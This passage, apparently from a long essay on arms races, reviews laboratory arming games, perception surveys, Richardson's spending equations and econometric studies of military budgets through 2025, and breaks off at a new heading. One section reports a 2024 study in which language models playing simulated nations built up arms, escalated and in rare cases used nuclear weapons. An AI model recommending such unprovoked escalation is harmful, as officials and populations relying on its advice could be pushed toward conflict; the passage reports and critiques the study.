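The students armed anyway. In the Base version, where both players could see each other's rockets, they spent AU$7.22 each on average, and someone struck in 13 of 29 pairs. Abbink and colleagues compared this with three variations:

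| Version | What was different | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets | Average in pairs without a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Both start with no rockets and see each other's total | 13 of 29 (45%) | AU$7.22 | AU$10.38 |
| Hidden | Neither sees the other's total | 3 of 29 (10%) | AU$7.60 | AU$7.96 |
| Asymmetry | One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | AU$2.43 | AU$3.17 |
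| Trade | As in Asymmetry, but the pair can also share AU$7 each round | 7 of 26 (27%) | AU$3.27 | AU$3.63 |

In 12 of the Base pairs, both players bought a rocket in every round and stayed at peace. Each spent AU$12 on rockets in a session that paid AU$31.50 on average, though two players who trusted each other could have kept the peace without spending anything. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead at some point. Thirteen of these ended in a strike, and in nine of those 13 the leader struck as soon as the gap appeared.

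Early in the game, a player who is ruined loses about AU$25, so a strike, which costs AU$1.50, is worthwhile if the leader thinks there is more than a 6% chance that the other player will otherwise overtake and strike. It is also worthwhile if it saves the leader from buying two more rockets, which is the motive for immediate war in Fearon's models. The students' own explanations point to fear. Among those who bought rockets in the Base and Hidden versions, 82% said they wanted insurance against a strike, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to strike. Three Base players struck in the last round, when they were ahead and had nothing left to protect themselves from, and their strikes look like spite because neither fear nor saving money can explain them.

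### Why secrecy stopped strikes but not arming

Hiding the rockets cut strikes by more than three-quarters. In 16 of the Hidden pairs, one player was ahead at some point, but neither knew it, and none of those pairs ended in a strike. All three strikes in this version were between players with equal numbers of rockets, and they ruined both players. One of the players who struck later said it had been a mistake.

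Secrecy removed the opportunity to attack but not the reason to arm for protection. A player who cannot see the other's arsenal cannot tell a safe strike from a suicidal one, but still has to worry about being struck, and a large arsenal still protects against an attacker who has fewer rockets. Average spending was almost the same in the two versions, although spending in the Base version was held down because six of its 13 strikes came in round two and ended the buying early. Among pairs without a strike, players who could see each other's arsenals spent about AU$2.40 more. Abbink and colleagues take this as a sign that visible rockets also deter, but only a suggestive one, because the Base pairs that stayed at peace were mostly those in which both players had kept up with each other.

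The result conflicts with a model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, in which uncertainty about military strength makes war more likely. It also seems to conflict with the case for inspections. But in the experiment, one extra rocket gave a Base player total victory, so a leading player who could see the gap knew it was safe to attack. If both sides could retaliate after a first strike, seeing the other's arsenal would not reveal a safe chance to attack, and early warning of cheating would be the more important effect of inspections. The experiment therefore applies better to two countries with a few vulnerable missiles than to two with submarines.

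### Imbalance and trade

In the Asymmetry version the two players could never be equal, and strikes rose to 70% of pairs. Nine of the players with the head start struck in the first round. Four others neither struck nor bought a rocket in that round, and the players who had started behind overtook and later ruined them. Spending was much lower than in the Base version, partly because strikes so often ended the game early for one side. But even the peaceful pairs spent less than a third as much as peaceful Base pairs, so early strikes probably don't explain the whole drop. With about 30 pairs in each version, the rise in strikes from the Base version is only just significant by the usual standard (p = 0.05).

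Larger imbalances were safer than small ones. Of the 21 strikes, 15 came when the players were half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs had a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A player who is half a rocket behind can take the lead with a single purchase, but a player who is one and a half behind cannot, so the leader can wait. This is a small-scale version of the break-out problem in Fearon's models. The result also complicates the idea that equality keeps the peace, because most strikes came when the gap was small enough for the weaker side to close.

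In the Trade version, each pair also had 60 seconds in every round to agree on how to divide AU$7. If their demands added up to more than AU$7, each kept only the lottery winnings. Strikes fell from 70% of pairs to 27%. Nearly nine in ten bargains in the peaceful pairs ended in an equal split, and only four of 228 failed. In the pairs that ended in a strike, three of 17 bargains failed.

A strike ended trade for good, so it now cost the striker future income as well as AU$1.50. But a minute of fair dealing every round may also have persuaded players that the other meant no harm, and the design cannot separate the two effects. Trade made players less likely to use their rockets, but their spending on rockets stayed about the same, so Abbink and colleagues' conclusion that trade makes arms races less common goes further than their figures support.

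An earlier experiment helps to explain why people in these games are so wary. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) used a game in which either player could ruin the other in any round, and a player who struck first was safe from then on. In some conditions up to 80% of players struck. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game and found no sign of pure nastiness but a strong fear of it. They also found that mutual trust reduced hostility considerably. Most of the players were defending themselves against malice that was rare or absent. In principle, better information about the other player would be enough to correct this mistaken belief.

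### When more arms make war more destructive

The players in these games had nothing to gain from conquest, but in *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues let players fight over a resource worth 100 experimental dollars in each round. The subjects, 108 students at George Mason University in Virginia, each played eight matches against changing partners. A match lasted four rounds on average. At the start, each player bought between zero and five units of arms, saw what the other had bought, and chose to share the resource or fight for it. If both chose to share, each received a part in proportion to its arms, but had to pay for those arms again in every round. If either chose to fight, a computer picked a winner, with chances in proportion to arms, and the winner took whatever was left of the resource for the rest of the match without paying for arms again.

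In one version, each unit of arms on either side destroyed a tenth of the resource if the players fought. In the other, a fight always destroyed a tenth, however well armed they were. Suppose each player holds two units of arms at a price of 10 each. Over four rounds, an armed peace is worth 4 × (50 − 20) = 120 to each player. If a fight always destroys a tenth, 90 is left in each round. An even chance of winning that amount in all four rounds is worth 180, or 160 after subtracting 20 for arms, so fighting is better. If destruction grows with arms, the four units leave only 60 in each round. Fighting is then worth 120 − 20 = 100, so peace is better.

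| | Arms cost 10 a unit | Arms cost 30 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| **Destruction grows with arms** | Players chose to fight 37.5% of the time and bought 3.03 units on average | 55%; 1.99 units |
| **Destruction is fixed** | 72.4%; 3.85 units | 69.8%; 2.65 units |

When arms cost 10, linking destruction to arms raised the share of peaceful choices from about 28% to 62.5%. Smith and colleagues call this an increase of "nearly a third", meaning percentage points, since the share more than doubled. Pairs stayed at peace less often than individual players chose it, because either player could start a fight. If the two players chose independently, about 39% of pairs would have stayed at peace with the link and 8% without it.

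The change in behaviour came from incentives, because players saw each other's arms in both versions and the link between arms and destruction gave them no new information about their partners. They still armed, however. When destruction grew with arms, the equilibrium was two units each, and players bought three. Peace at that level was worth 80 to each player, compared with 200 if neither had armed. Fear of a terrible war made fighting less attractive but did little to discourage arming, because better-armed players still received a larger share of the resource.

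When destruction grew with arms, tripling the price of arms led players to buy fewer units, spend about twice as much in total, and fight more often. Players had to pay for arms again in every round of peace but only once if they fought, so the higher price added more to the cost of peace than to the cost of fighting. This matches the logic of Fearon's 2018 model, in which the cost of deterrence can make war attractive. The evidence is weaker here because the experimenters rounded negative match results up to zero, which affected about 30% of results at the higher price. Smith and colleagues do not rule out that this made fighting look less risky.

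### Testing whether fear spreads

In Baliga and Sjöström's theory, a few governments that always arm can frighten everyone else into arming, and a conversation can sometimes prevent it. Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested both claims on 160 students at the University of Birmingham. Each played once, against an anonymous partner, and knew only his or her own cost of arming. Arming alone gained 5 points, being caught unarmed lost 11, and there were three kinds of player:

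| Kind of player | Share of players | Cost of arming | Does best to arm if the chance that the other will arm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 3 | Any at all |
| Fairly aggressive | 40% | 5.1 | Above about 2% |
| Normal | 50% | 9 in one version, 8 in the other | Above two-thirds at 9, above one-half at 8 |

Fear should spread in two steps. The aggressive players, who are a tenth of the total, arm first, and the risk of meeting one leads the fairly aggressive players to arm too. A normal player then faces a 50% chance of meeting an armed partner, which is too low to make arming worthwhile at a cost of 9. Khan expected everyone to arm at a cost of 8.

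Without communication, 22 of 40 players armed at the higher cost and 26 of 40 at the lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Khan suggests that the students could not follow a long chain of beliefs about beliefs, but the chain here was short. The test was also weak, because at a cost of 8 a normal player who expects the other two kinds to arm is indifferent between arming and holding back. A cost of 7 would have been a better test. The results neither confirm that fear spreads in this way nor count much against it.

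Communication had a much clearer effect. When players could write each other a free message before choosing, only three of 40 armed at either cost. The large drop fits Baliga and Sjöström's theory, in which talk can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero when governments that always arm are rare. But in their model such governments still promise restraint and then arm, whereas in the experiment about four in every 40 players were aggressive and at most three of them armed.

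If some aggressive players did hold back, it was probably because students keep promises when breaking them earns little. An aggressive player who armed against an unarmed partner earned £1 more than under mutual restraint, and the partner lost £5.50. Many people would not do that to a fellow student for £1. A government that suspected its rival of seeking a decisive weapon would have less reason to trust such a promise, and might have more to gain from breaking its own. The experiment does show that people can reach mutual restraint by talking, without outside enforcement, when they would gain little by arming.

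Khan also tested the theory that an extremist can provoke a race, by having a third person recommend a choice to the players. In some versions of the experiment, more players chose the aggressive option when there was a recommendation, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Players may have ignored the recommendations, or found the peaceful option safe or fair. A recommendation on a screen is also much less provocative than Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount.

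Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's theory that a state can prove its good intentions by taking a moderate risk. As the theory predicts, peaceful players recognised each other best when the stakes of the first round were moderate. But players still had a good deal of doubt after even the most convincing gestures, and two peaceful players often competed anyway. Low initial trust also made cooperation much harder.

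Together with the earlier calculation that the range of workable first steps shrinks as trust falls, this is a serious problem for Kydd's claim that peaceful states can succeed from any starting level of trust. Reassurance works best between people who already partly trust each other, and rivals in an arms race usually do not.

### What each side thought the other wanted

In laboratory games, the experimenter sets the payoffs. To find out which game real rivals were playing, the psychologist Scott Plous surveyed members of the United States Senate and a group of people who stood in for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed both sides' public declarations. In 1985 most scholars who used game theory treated the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, but Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, concluded that it was better described as a "perceptual dilemma".

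Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, defines a perceptual dilemma by three conditions. Both sides prefer mutual reductions to every other outcome, both want above all to avoid disarming while the other arms, and each thinks that the other would most like to be the only one armed. Both sides therefore have the preferences of a stag hunt, but each believes that its rival has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Each expects the other to arm whatever happens, and so arms too. The rival takes this as proof of its own suspicion, so neither learns that both preferred mutual reductions.

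If this is right, a change of belief would have been enough to end the Cold War race. Two years after the survey, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous 1987) reported an experiment on what might bring that change about. Subjects faced an opponent who either copied their moves throughout or cooperated unconditionally for a period before copying them. Copying alone kept both the perceptual dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma competitive. Starting with unconditional cooperation produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. Copying fails because a suspicious subject who arms then meets an armed opponent and sees the suspicion confirmed. A player who wanted only to exploit would not be expected to make an unprovoked concession. Plous recommended a clear series of disarmament initiatives with a time limit, which would cap the risk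 if the rival turned out to be greedy.

The evidence about what the superpowers wanted is weaker than the experimental evidence. Senators who preferred American superiority would have had reasons to tell a researcher that they preferred mutual reductions, and the Soviet answers came from substitutes. For the 1993 article, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate the preferences of American and Soviet leaders. They had less reason to flatter either side, but no special knowledge of what those leaders wanted. In a separate Australian survey, parliamentarians, members of the Chamber of Commerce, army personnel and peace groups more often saw the relationship as a prisoner's dilemma than as a perceptual dilemma. Plous accepted that the two countries' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, and claimed only that the perceptual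 dilemma was by then the better description. The surveys make it plausible that many people on each side underestimated how much the other wanted restraint, but they cannot establish that the leaders who ordered the weapons made the same mistake.

### Imagining the other side's point of view

If each side misjudges the other's motives, asking people to consider the other side's perspective might help. The idea has supporters in universities, and according to the Journal of Politics blog's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, it also influenced the foreign policy doctrines of the last two Democratic administrations in the United States.

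For *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran parallel survey experiments on the public in China and the United States. People in both countries reasoned in ways consistent with the security dilemma. Asking them to take the other country's perspective did not reliably calm them and sometimes made them more hostile, depending on their existing beliefs.

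An American who thinks that China's leaders want to dominate Asia, and who tries to think as they do, will imagine plans for dominating Asia. The exercise provides no new facts about the rival, so it can strengthen a mistaken belief as easily as correct it. Plous's experiment worked because the opponent did something unexpected, which people cannot learn about a rival through imagination alone. Abbe (2026), in a monograph for American policymakers, draws a similar conclusion from behavioural research on both countries, warning that perspective-taking has its own biases and can amplify conflict.

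Voters also matter to an arms race because a leader who agrees to hold back has to defend the decision at home. In an experiment during the US-China trade war, Quek found that some ways of presenting backing down as a win reduced the damage to the Chinese government's standing with its public. But when the American side used the same presentation, it could undermine the Chinese government's attempt to back down, even when the United States was the one giving way. Two governments trying to leave a race together could run into the same problem if each has to tell its own public that it came out ahead.

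### From students and voters to cabinets

Abbink and colleagues suggest that leaders with expert advisers might reason well enough to reach the peaceful, unarmed outcome that the students in their experiment missed. But they also cite the mathematician Robert Aumann's warning that even a slight doubt about whether everybody is rational can change what rational players do. More advisers would not remove that doubt, because it concerns the other side's rationality.

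The levels of arming and fighting in these games clearly do not carry over to real states. A Monash student who bought a rocket every round spent between 29% and 59% of what the lottery paid, depending on luck, while American defence spending in 1967, during the Cold War, was 9.1% of national output. Striking was also unrealistically cheap. An attacker spent AU$1.50 to cost the victim perhaps AU$25, and faced no retaliation or fallout and little moral burden. Differences between versions of a game are more likely to carry over, because they show whether people arm or fight more or less when a rival's arsenal becomes invisible or a fight becomes more destructive. Kertzer has found elsewhere that political elites and ordinary people tend to respond similarly to experimental treatments, which gives some support to this use of the evidence.

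Even so, nearly all of these subjects acted alone, within an hour or two, against someone they would never knowingly meet again. Ministers argue with each other for months, and have intelligence reports, allies and a long history with the rival. That history might give them grounds for trust that strangers lack, or it might equally leave them with grievances that no experimenter could reproduce.

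### Language models in the place of governments

Some researchers have replaced the people with language models, which can play long games many times at low cost. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight simulated nations interact over 14 simulated days, with the same model playing every nation in a given run. Each turn, a nation could negotiate, trade, disarm, build up its forces or attack, among other actions. Some runs began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no crisis. The researchers tested five models available at the time, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Llama. All five escalated in some form, and the nations they played tended to build up arms against each other. In rare cases the models used nuclear weapons. Their explanations for their choices often involved deterrence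 or the advantage of striking first.

These runs resemble an arms race, but they are hard to compare with the students' games. No experimenter paid the models or fixed what each outcome was worth to a nation, so there is no way to tell whether mutual arming left the simulated nations worse off by their own standards, as a strategic trap requires. The models also learned from human writing, and scholars of international politics have written much more about how countries escalate than about how they de-escalate, so a model that arms may be reproducing that literature instead of responding to danger. And when one model plays all eight nations, they all share the same tendencies, which makes the simulation a poor imitation of two governments that misunderstand each other.

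The five models are also several generations old, so how often they armed doesn't show how current ones would behave. A simulation of this kind is more useful for checking a particular system before officials ask it for advice about a rival's build-up. In that check, whether the model recommends arming when the rival has given no reason for it matters more than whether it decides as a cabinet would.

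## Do rivals' military budgets respond to each other?

Governments pay for their arms with real money and have to live with the results, unlike players in a laboratory. If each side responds to the other, the response ought to appear in their budgets. Richardson looked for it in the defence spending of four European powers before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other:

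| £ million | France | Russia | Germany | Austria-Hungary | Total | Lead of France and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 48.6 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 20.8 | 199.2 | 31.4 |
| 1910 | 50.9 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 23.4 | 204.8 | 34.0 |
| 1911 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 62.5 | 24.6 | 214.9 | 40.7 |
| 1912 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 25.5 | 238.7 | 51.3 |
| 1913 | 74.7 | 92.0 | 95.4 | 26.9 | 289.0 | 44.4 |

### Richardson's four points

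Because the two alliances were of similar size, Richardson assumed that they behaved alike, with the same defence coefficient *k* and the same fatigue coefficient *a*. Adding his two equations then gives a single equation for the total:

d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + g + h

For *x* and *y* he used each side's budget minus its exports to the other, U − U₀ for the first alliance and V − V₀ for the second. Richardson (1938), in *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, described this difference more generally as threats minus co-operation, and counted travel and correspondence as co-operation along with trade. If exports are constant, the equation becomes:

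d(U + V)/dt = (k − a)(U + V − C), where C = U₀ + V₀ − (g + h)/(k − a)

So if the equations hold, a graph of the yearly rise in total spending against total spending is a straight line. Its slope is *k* − *a*, and it crosses zero where total spending equals C.

Five budgets give four points. Between 1909 and 1910, for example, the total averaged £202.0 million and rose by £5.6 million:

| | Average total (£ million) | Rise (£ million) | Rise on the best-fitting line |
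|---|---|---|---|
| 1909–10 | 202.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 1910–11 | 209.85 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| 1911–12 | 226.8 | 23.8 | 23.3 |
| 1912–13 | 263.85 | 50.3 | 50.4 |

The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* put the slope at about 0.73 a year and the crossing near £195 million. On Richardson's reading, the positive slope means that reaction outweighed fatigue and the race was a runaway. The excess over £195 million more than doubled every year, from £4 million in 1909 to £94 million in 1913. If spending had stayed on the same line, the four powers would have spent nearly £400 million in 1914.

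Richardson put the crossing at £194 million and took it as a measure of goodwill, the amount of military spending that trade and other contact between the alliances would just have cancelled out. In 1909 the four powers spent more, £199 million. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) reproduces his comments on the result. He had been "incredulous about the marvelously good fit", and concluded that foreign politics then lay somewhere between "the predictability of the moon and the freedom of an unmarried young man".

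However, the crossing measures goodwill minus grievances. If the two alliances had no grievances, C is the value of their trade, about £195 million. If their grievances together added £20 million a year to spending, the same crossing would imply trade of about £222 million. The four points are not enough to separate goodwill from grievances.

The points cannot establish much about the line, because its slope and intercept can both be adjusted to fit them. They are also not fully independent, because the budgets for 1910, 1911 and 1912 are each used in two of them. Any total that grows by a larger amount each year will give an upward slope.

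The sum also hides the reaction that Richardson was looking for, because the slope of the line depends only on *k* − *a*. For example, two pairs of values give the same line. If *k* is 1.73 and *a* is 1, each alliance responds strongly to the other. If *k* is 0 and *a* is −0.73, neither responds to the other, and each budget grows faster the larger it is, perhaps because a larger military establishment can press for larger increases.

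The lead of one alliance over the other allows a sharper test. If the two behaved alike, subtracting one equation from the other gives:

d(x − y)/dt = −(k + a)(x − y) + g − h

With positive coefficients, the Franco-Russian lead should move towards a fixed level in steps that shrink each year. Instead it grew by £2.6 million, £6.7 million and £10.6 million, then fell by £6.9 million. So the assumptions that fit the two sides' total spending well do not fit the difference between them, mainly because of Germany. The German budget barely changed from 1909 to 1911, while France and Russia added £12.5 million to theirs. It then jumped by 40% in 1913. The jump may well have been a response to the other side, but it came late and all at once, which Richardson's smooth equations cannot produce.

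### Why two budgets can rise together

Statisticians call this an identification problem, because quite different processes can produce the same figures. Smith suggests that each country's spending may grow because of pressures inside it, such as lobbying by the armed services and arms firms, or that both countries may be responding to a third rather than to each other.

India's and Pakistan's military budgets can rise together without India reacting to Pakistan. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American research institute, described Pakistan as building nuclear forces to deter an Indian conventional attack, while India was mainly strengthening its deterrent against China. If India arms in response to China, and Pakistan in response to India, both budgets rise. New technology can have a similar effect, since two rivals may replace their old aircraft at about the same time without reacting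 to each other.

Even when both sides do react, their budgets may not reveal how strongly. In the main example of Richardson's equations, A wants half a unit more for every unit B holds, and B does the same. Suppose that A's grievance varies between 0, 3 and 6 over the years while B's stays at 3, and that arms settle each time:

| A's grievance | A's arms | B's arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
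| 6 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose rivals A and B each add half a unit of arms for every unit the other adds, and something other than B's arms changes A's spending while B's reaction line stays fixed. The data then lie on B's line, and A's arms rise by two units for every unit of B's. A statistician who took this for A's reaction would get 2 when the true figure is ½. Economists have the same trouble with prices and quantities, which depend on both supply and demand. To estimate A's reaction, a statistician needs something that changes B's arms but does not affect A's directly, such as a fall in B's income. Sheikh and Aslam's *Is There an Arms Race Between Pakistan and India?* uses the generalised method of moments, which relies on outside variables of this kind, often past values of the series themselves.

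### What a statistician has to decide

Governments set budgets once a year, so the equations need yearly steps before anyone can estimate them:

xₜ = (1 − a)xₜ₋₁ + kyₜ₋₁ + g + error

Here xₜ is A's spending this year, and xₜ₋₁ and yₜ₋₁ are A's and B's spending last year. The error term covers everything else that affects A's budget. A positive *k* too large to be due to chance counts as evidence that A reacts to B's spending.

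This form of the equation assumes a one-year lag, so it may miss a government that takes three years to respond. It also assumes that the coefficients stay the same throughout the period, which is less likely over long periods, but short periods provide too few budgets. Smith adds that last year's budget usually predicts this year's very well, which leaves little for the rival's spending to explain. Rattinger's *Econometrics and Arms Races* (1976) was already reviewing problems of this sort.

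A statistician must also decide what *x* and *y* measure, because the choice can determine whether a build-up appears at all. The most widely used figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Its *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025* reports that China's spending rose by 62% in real terms between 2016 and 2025. But China spent 1.7% of its national output on the military in 2025, the same as its average for 2016–24. Real spending measures how much force a rival might face, while the share of output measures how much China is sacrificing for it.

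SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026) warns against calling military spending totals "arms spending", because pay, running costs and other items usually make up more than half. Definitions of military spending also differ. NATO's estimate for Canada in 2025 is $5 billion higher than SIPRI's, on a total of $37.5 billion.

Changes in prices and exchange rates also make military budgets hard to compare. Iran's spending rose in its own currency in 2025 but fell by 5.6% after adjusting for inflation of 42%. If a country's currency loses a fifth of its value against the dollar, its budget in dollars also falls by a fifth, even if it has dismissed no soldiers. An equation that uses dollar figures counts this as a cut in arms, so if the rival's budget rises that year, the rival will seem to have armed in response to disarmament.

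Rivals' military budgets can rise together just because both economies are growing. If two economies each grow by 5% a year and each spend 3% of output on defence, their military budgets will also grow by 5% a year. This will look like an arms race in a regression that leaves out income.

Because each test involves so many decisions, a failed one might mean that the rivals do not react to each other, or only that one of the decisions was wrong. Smith also sees a danger that researchers will try different measures, lags and periods until one combination confirms what they already believed.

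### India and Pakistan, Greece and Turkey, and the superpowers

In *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, Dunne and Smith (2007) found better evidence of a stable Richardson relation for India and Pakistan than for most pairs of rivals, using the two countries' military spending in constant dollars from 1962 to 1997. The relation seemed to break down after 1997, at about the time both countries became openly nuclear powers. One possible reason is that nuclear weapons changed how much an extra tank or aircraft was worth to each side, which would have changed their incentives and therefore the coefficients. Dunne and Smith concluded that arms race coefficients are generally unlikely to stay constant.

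Other researchers have reached very different results for the same pair. In 1994 Ido Oren added an index of hostility, based on records of events between the two countries. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2007), in *The Demand for Military Expenditure in Developing Countries*, report that Oren found that hostility raised spending, but that each country spent less when its rival spent more. According to Oren, earlier studies had produced every possible combination of signs and significance. These results need not contradict the stable relation for 1962–97. If a war scare raises both budgets, an equation that omits hostility will attribute the scare's effect to the rival's budget.

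*Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) tests for a looser link. Two series are cointegrated if each wanders but they keep returning to a fixed relation. The cointegration is asymmetric if they return faster from one side of that relation than from the other. For example, a government might close a gap quickly when it is behind and slowly when it is ahead. Richardson's linear model cannot represent this difference.

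The same 2008 study singles out Greece and Turkey for poor results, even though they look like an ideal case, as neighbours and NATO allies with a long quarrel. It gives the choice of model and measurement problems as possible reasons. Dunne and colleagues estimated Turkey's response to its rivals' spending between 1981 and 1997 and found a positive effect too small to distinguish from chance. Turkey's spending did rise with hostility towards Iraq. Greece is therefore only one of the threats Turkey arms against, and its effect will be hard to detect with a two-country equation.

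Researchers have also applied the equations to the United States and the Soviet Union, but Dunne and colleagues describe the overall success of such work as limited. One obstacle in the Soviet case was unreliable data, since American intelligence had great difficulty counting Soviet weapons even in the 1970s and 1980s. A government can react only to what it believes its rival has, so an equation that uses later, better figures would miss an American response to a mistaken estimate. Better information could slow an arms race driven by such mistakes, though.

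Weak results do not prove that rivals ignore each other. Two governments in a strategic trap may spend the same amount every year, and a statistician cannot estimate a reaction if neither budget changes. Rivals may also compete in quality, or with different weapons. Smith's example of an asymmetric race is castle builders against makers of siege equipment. Dunne and Smith suggest that such races, particularly between governments and non-governmental opponents, may matter more than symmetric races, which researchers prefer because they are easier to estimate.

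### Evidence from many countries at once

A single pair of countries provides only a few dozen budgets, so some researchers pool data from many countries. Rosh (1988) defined a country's "security web" as its neighbours and any other powers that could affect its safety, and found that countries whose webs spent a larger share of output on the military also spent a larger share themselves. Collier and Hoeffler (2004) used five-year averages and found that neighbours' military spending had a fairly large effect on a country's own, which they attributed to imitation rather than threat.

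Dunne and colleagues used yearly figures for 98 developing countries from 1981 to 1997. Their equation explains the military burden, or the share of output that goes to the military. It separates the spending of "potential enemies" from that of the whole security web, and allows for permanent differences between countries. Some of the coefficients are:

| | Coefficient | What it implies for the military burden |
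|---|---|---|
| Potential enemies' spending | 0.039 | 2.7% higher if their spending doubles |
| Security web's spending | −0.030 | 2.1% lower if its spending doubles (barely significant) |
| War with another country | 0.57 | 77% higher |
| Civil war, on a scale from 0 to 4 | 0.11 | 12% higher for each step |

The estimated response to enemies' military spending is highly statistically significant but small. A country that spends 4% of its output on the military would spend about 4.1% after its enemies doubled their budgets, whereas being at war would raise its spending to about 7%. If two rivals both reacted this weakly to each other, a disturbance to either's spending would die out almost at once.

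The average hides large differences between countries. When Dunne and colleagues estimated each country's reaction separately, 19 of the 48 coefficients they could estimate were positive and significant, five were negative and significant, and the rest were indistinguishable from zero. The coefficients ranged from −2.5 to 1.9. A coefficient of 1.9 means that a country's burden almost quadruples when its enemies double their spending, and it is hard to believe that any government would react this strongly for long. Dunne and colleagues therefore reject the idea that an estimate from many countries measures an "average arms race". Budgets in a region may also rise together because of a nearby war, or fall together because several countries become democratic, as in South America in the 1980s.

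They then added variables for the beginning and end of hostile relationships, because enemies' total spending can rise either when an existing enemy spends more or when a country acquires a new enemy, and the first coefficient combines the two. With these variables included, the effect of enemies' spending shrank and was no longer significant. Of the 52 new variables, 22 were significantly positive and 10 were significantly negative. Israel, for example, spent more while it was hostile to Jordan, with which it signed a peace treaty in 1994, but showed no tendency to match its enemies' budgets.

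In Richardson's terms, this is better evidence for grievances than for defence coefficients. It fits his argument that disarmament without satisfaction does not last, but it is only suggestive. The variables record whether a hostile relationship existed, not how intense it was, and they do not cover rivalries that lasted throughout the period, such as India and Pakistan's. A rival's arms may also have made the relationship hostile.

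### Military budgets in 2025

The world spent $2,887 billion on the military in 2025, or 2.5% of its output. Spending rose for the eleventh year in a row and was 41% higher than a decade earlier. SIPRI connects the changes in individual countries with a variety of causes:

| | Spending in 2025 | Real change from 2024 | Cause or purpose, according to SIPRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $954 billion | −7.5% | No new military aid for Ukraine |
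| China | $336 billion | +7.4% | Modernising all its forces by 2035 |
| Russia | $190 billion | +5.9% | War in Ukraine |
| India | $92.1 billion | +8.9% | Fighting with Pakistan in May 2025 |
| Türkiye | $30.0 billion | +7.2% | Its own arms industry; operations in Iraq, Somalia and Syria |
| Algeria | $25.4 billion | +11% | Tension with Morocco, especially over Western Sahara |
| Pakistan | $11.9 billion | +11% | Orders placed after the fighting with India; earlier contracts |
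| Morocco | $6.3 billion | +6.6% | Tension with Algeria |

In 2025 American military spending fell while China's rose. The American total fell because of a drop in military aid, which SIPRI counts as spending by the donor. The United States spent more on its own nuclear and conventional weapons, partly to deter China, so an equation that used only the 2025 totals would give the false impression that it cuts its arms when China builds. Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026, and President Trump has proposed $1.5 trillion for 2027.

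India and Pakistan both increased their spending, but the fighting could explain both increases even if neither government was matching the other's budget. Guyana, a clearer case, increased its spending by 16% in response to Venezuela's claim to the Essequibo region. It cannot have been matching Venezuela's budget, because Venezuela has not published military spending figures for several years.

Spending in Europe rose by 14%, which SIPRI attributes mainly to the war in Ukraine and to doubts about whether the United States would defend its allies. Richardson's equations can include doubts about an ally only in the grievance term, because they concern a friend's reliability rather than an enemy's arms. In 2025 NATO members agreed to raise military and related spending to 5% of output by 2035. If they keep to that target, their budgets will grow with their economies whatever Russia spends,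 even though fear of Russia was one reason for setting it.

### The case that armament comes from within

The political scientist Dieter Senghaas was more critical of the action-reaction account than the statisticians were. Smith quotes him as saying that research on the history of individual weapons had shown it to be "at least highly dubious, if not completely false". Senghaas thought that each country's own armament policy drove its spending. Nils Petter Gleditsch has listed many such explanations, including the influence of interest groups, authoritarian rule and the demands of leading an alliance.

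If Senghaas is right, governments that arm against each other may not be in a strategic trap. A government that arms to please its own industry and generals would not want mutual restraint. Reassurance from its rival or a treaty would not change that, so reform would have to begin in domestic politics.

Some current figures fit Senghaas's view that military budgets have domestic causes. China has raised its military spending for 31 years in a row, through periods of very different relations with its rivals, while spending a steady share of output over the past decade. More than a fifth of Türkiye's military spending in 2025 went to a fund that supports its arms industry. But purely domestic causes cannot easily explain why wars and new enemies have such clear effects on spending across 98 countries, or why American military spending fell by roughly a third in real terms between the late 1980s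 and the late 1990s, as the Soviet Union weakened and collapsed. About two-thirds of American spending remained after the main rival had gone, so Senghaas was probably right about a large part of the budget, but not all of it. Domestic pressure and rivalry can also work together, since a general who wants a new aircraft can get it more easily if the rival has just bought one.

Richardson's equations can accommodate the domestic view. If *k* is zero, a country's military spending depends only on its grievances and its own past spending, and Senghaas's theory becomes a special case. Smith defends the equations as a way to organise thinking, comparing them to supply and demand curves, which economists use without expecting every price to lie exactly on them. Beckmann and colleagues, by contrast, take the equations literally, so they count departures from them as failures.

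Smith's defence is reasonable if the model is used to decide which questions to ask about a rivalry, such as what each side would spend if the other had no weapons. It is not enough for forecasting a race or judging whether it is about to escalate without limit. Whether a race escalates that way depends on whether *ab* is greater than *kl*, and so on the size of all four coefficients. India and Pakistan provided 36 years of unusually regular data, but an analyst who used them in 1997 to predict the next few budgets would have been wrong almost immediately.

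## Do arms races lead to war?

Rivals' military budgets may respond to each other without making war more likely. An armed equilibrium can last for decades without fighting, and a runaway race can end in a change of policy. Richardson thought that arms races sometimes did make war more likely. A critic named Piaggio objected that a runaway race could end in bankruptcy instead. Richardson replied that he knew of no state that an arms race had bankrupted, and that the strain on diplomacy could become so great that "the outbreak of war is felt as a relief". This gives a motive for war but does not specify the point at which a government would act on it.

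### Richardson's count

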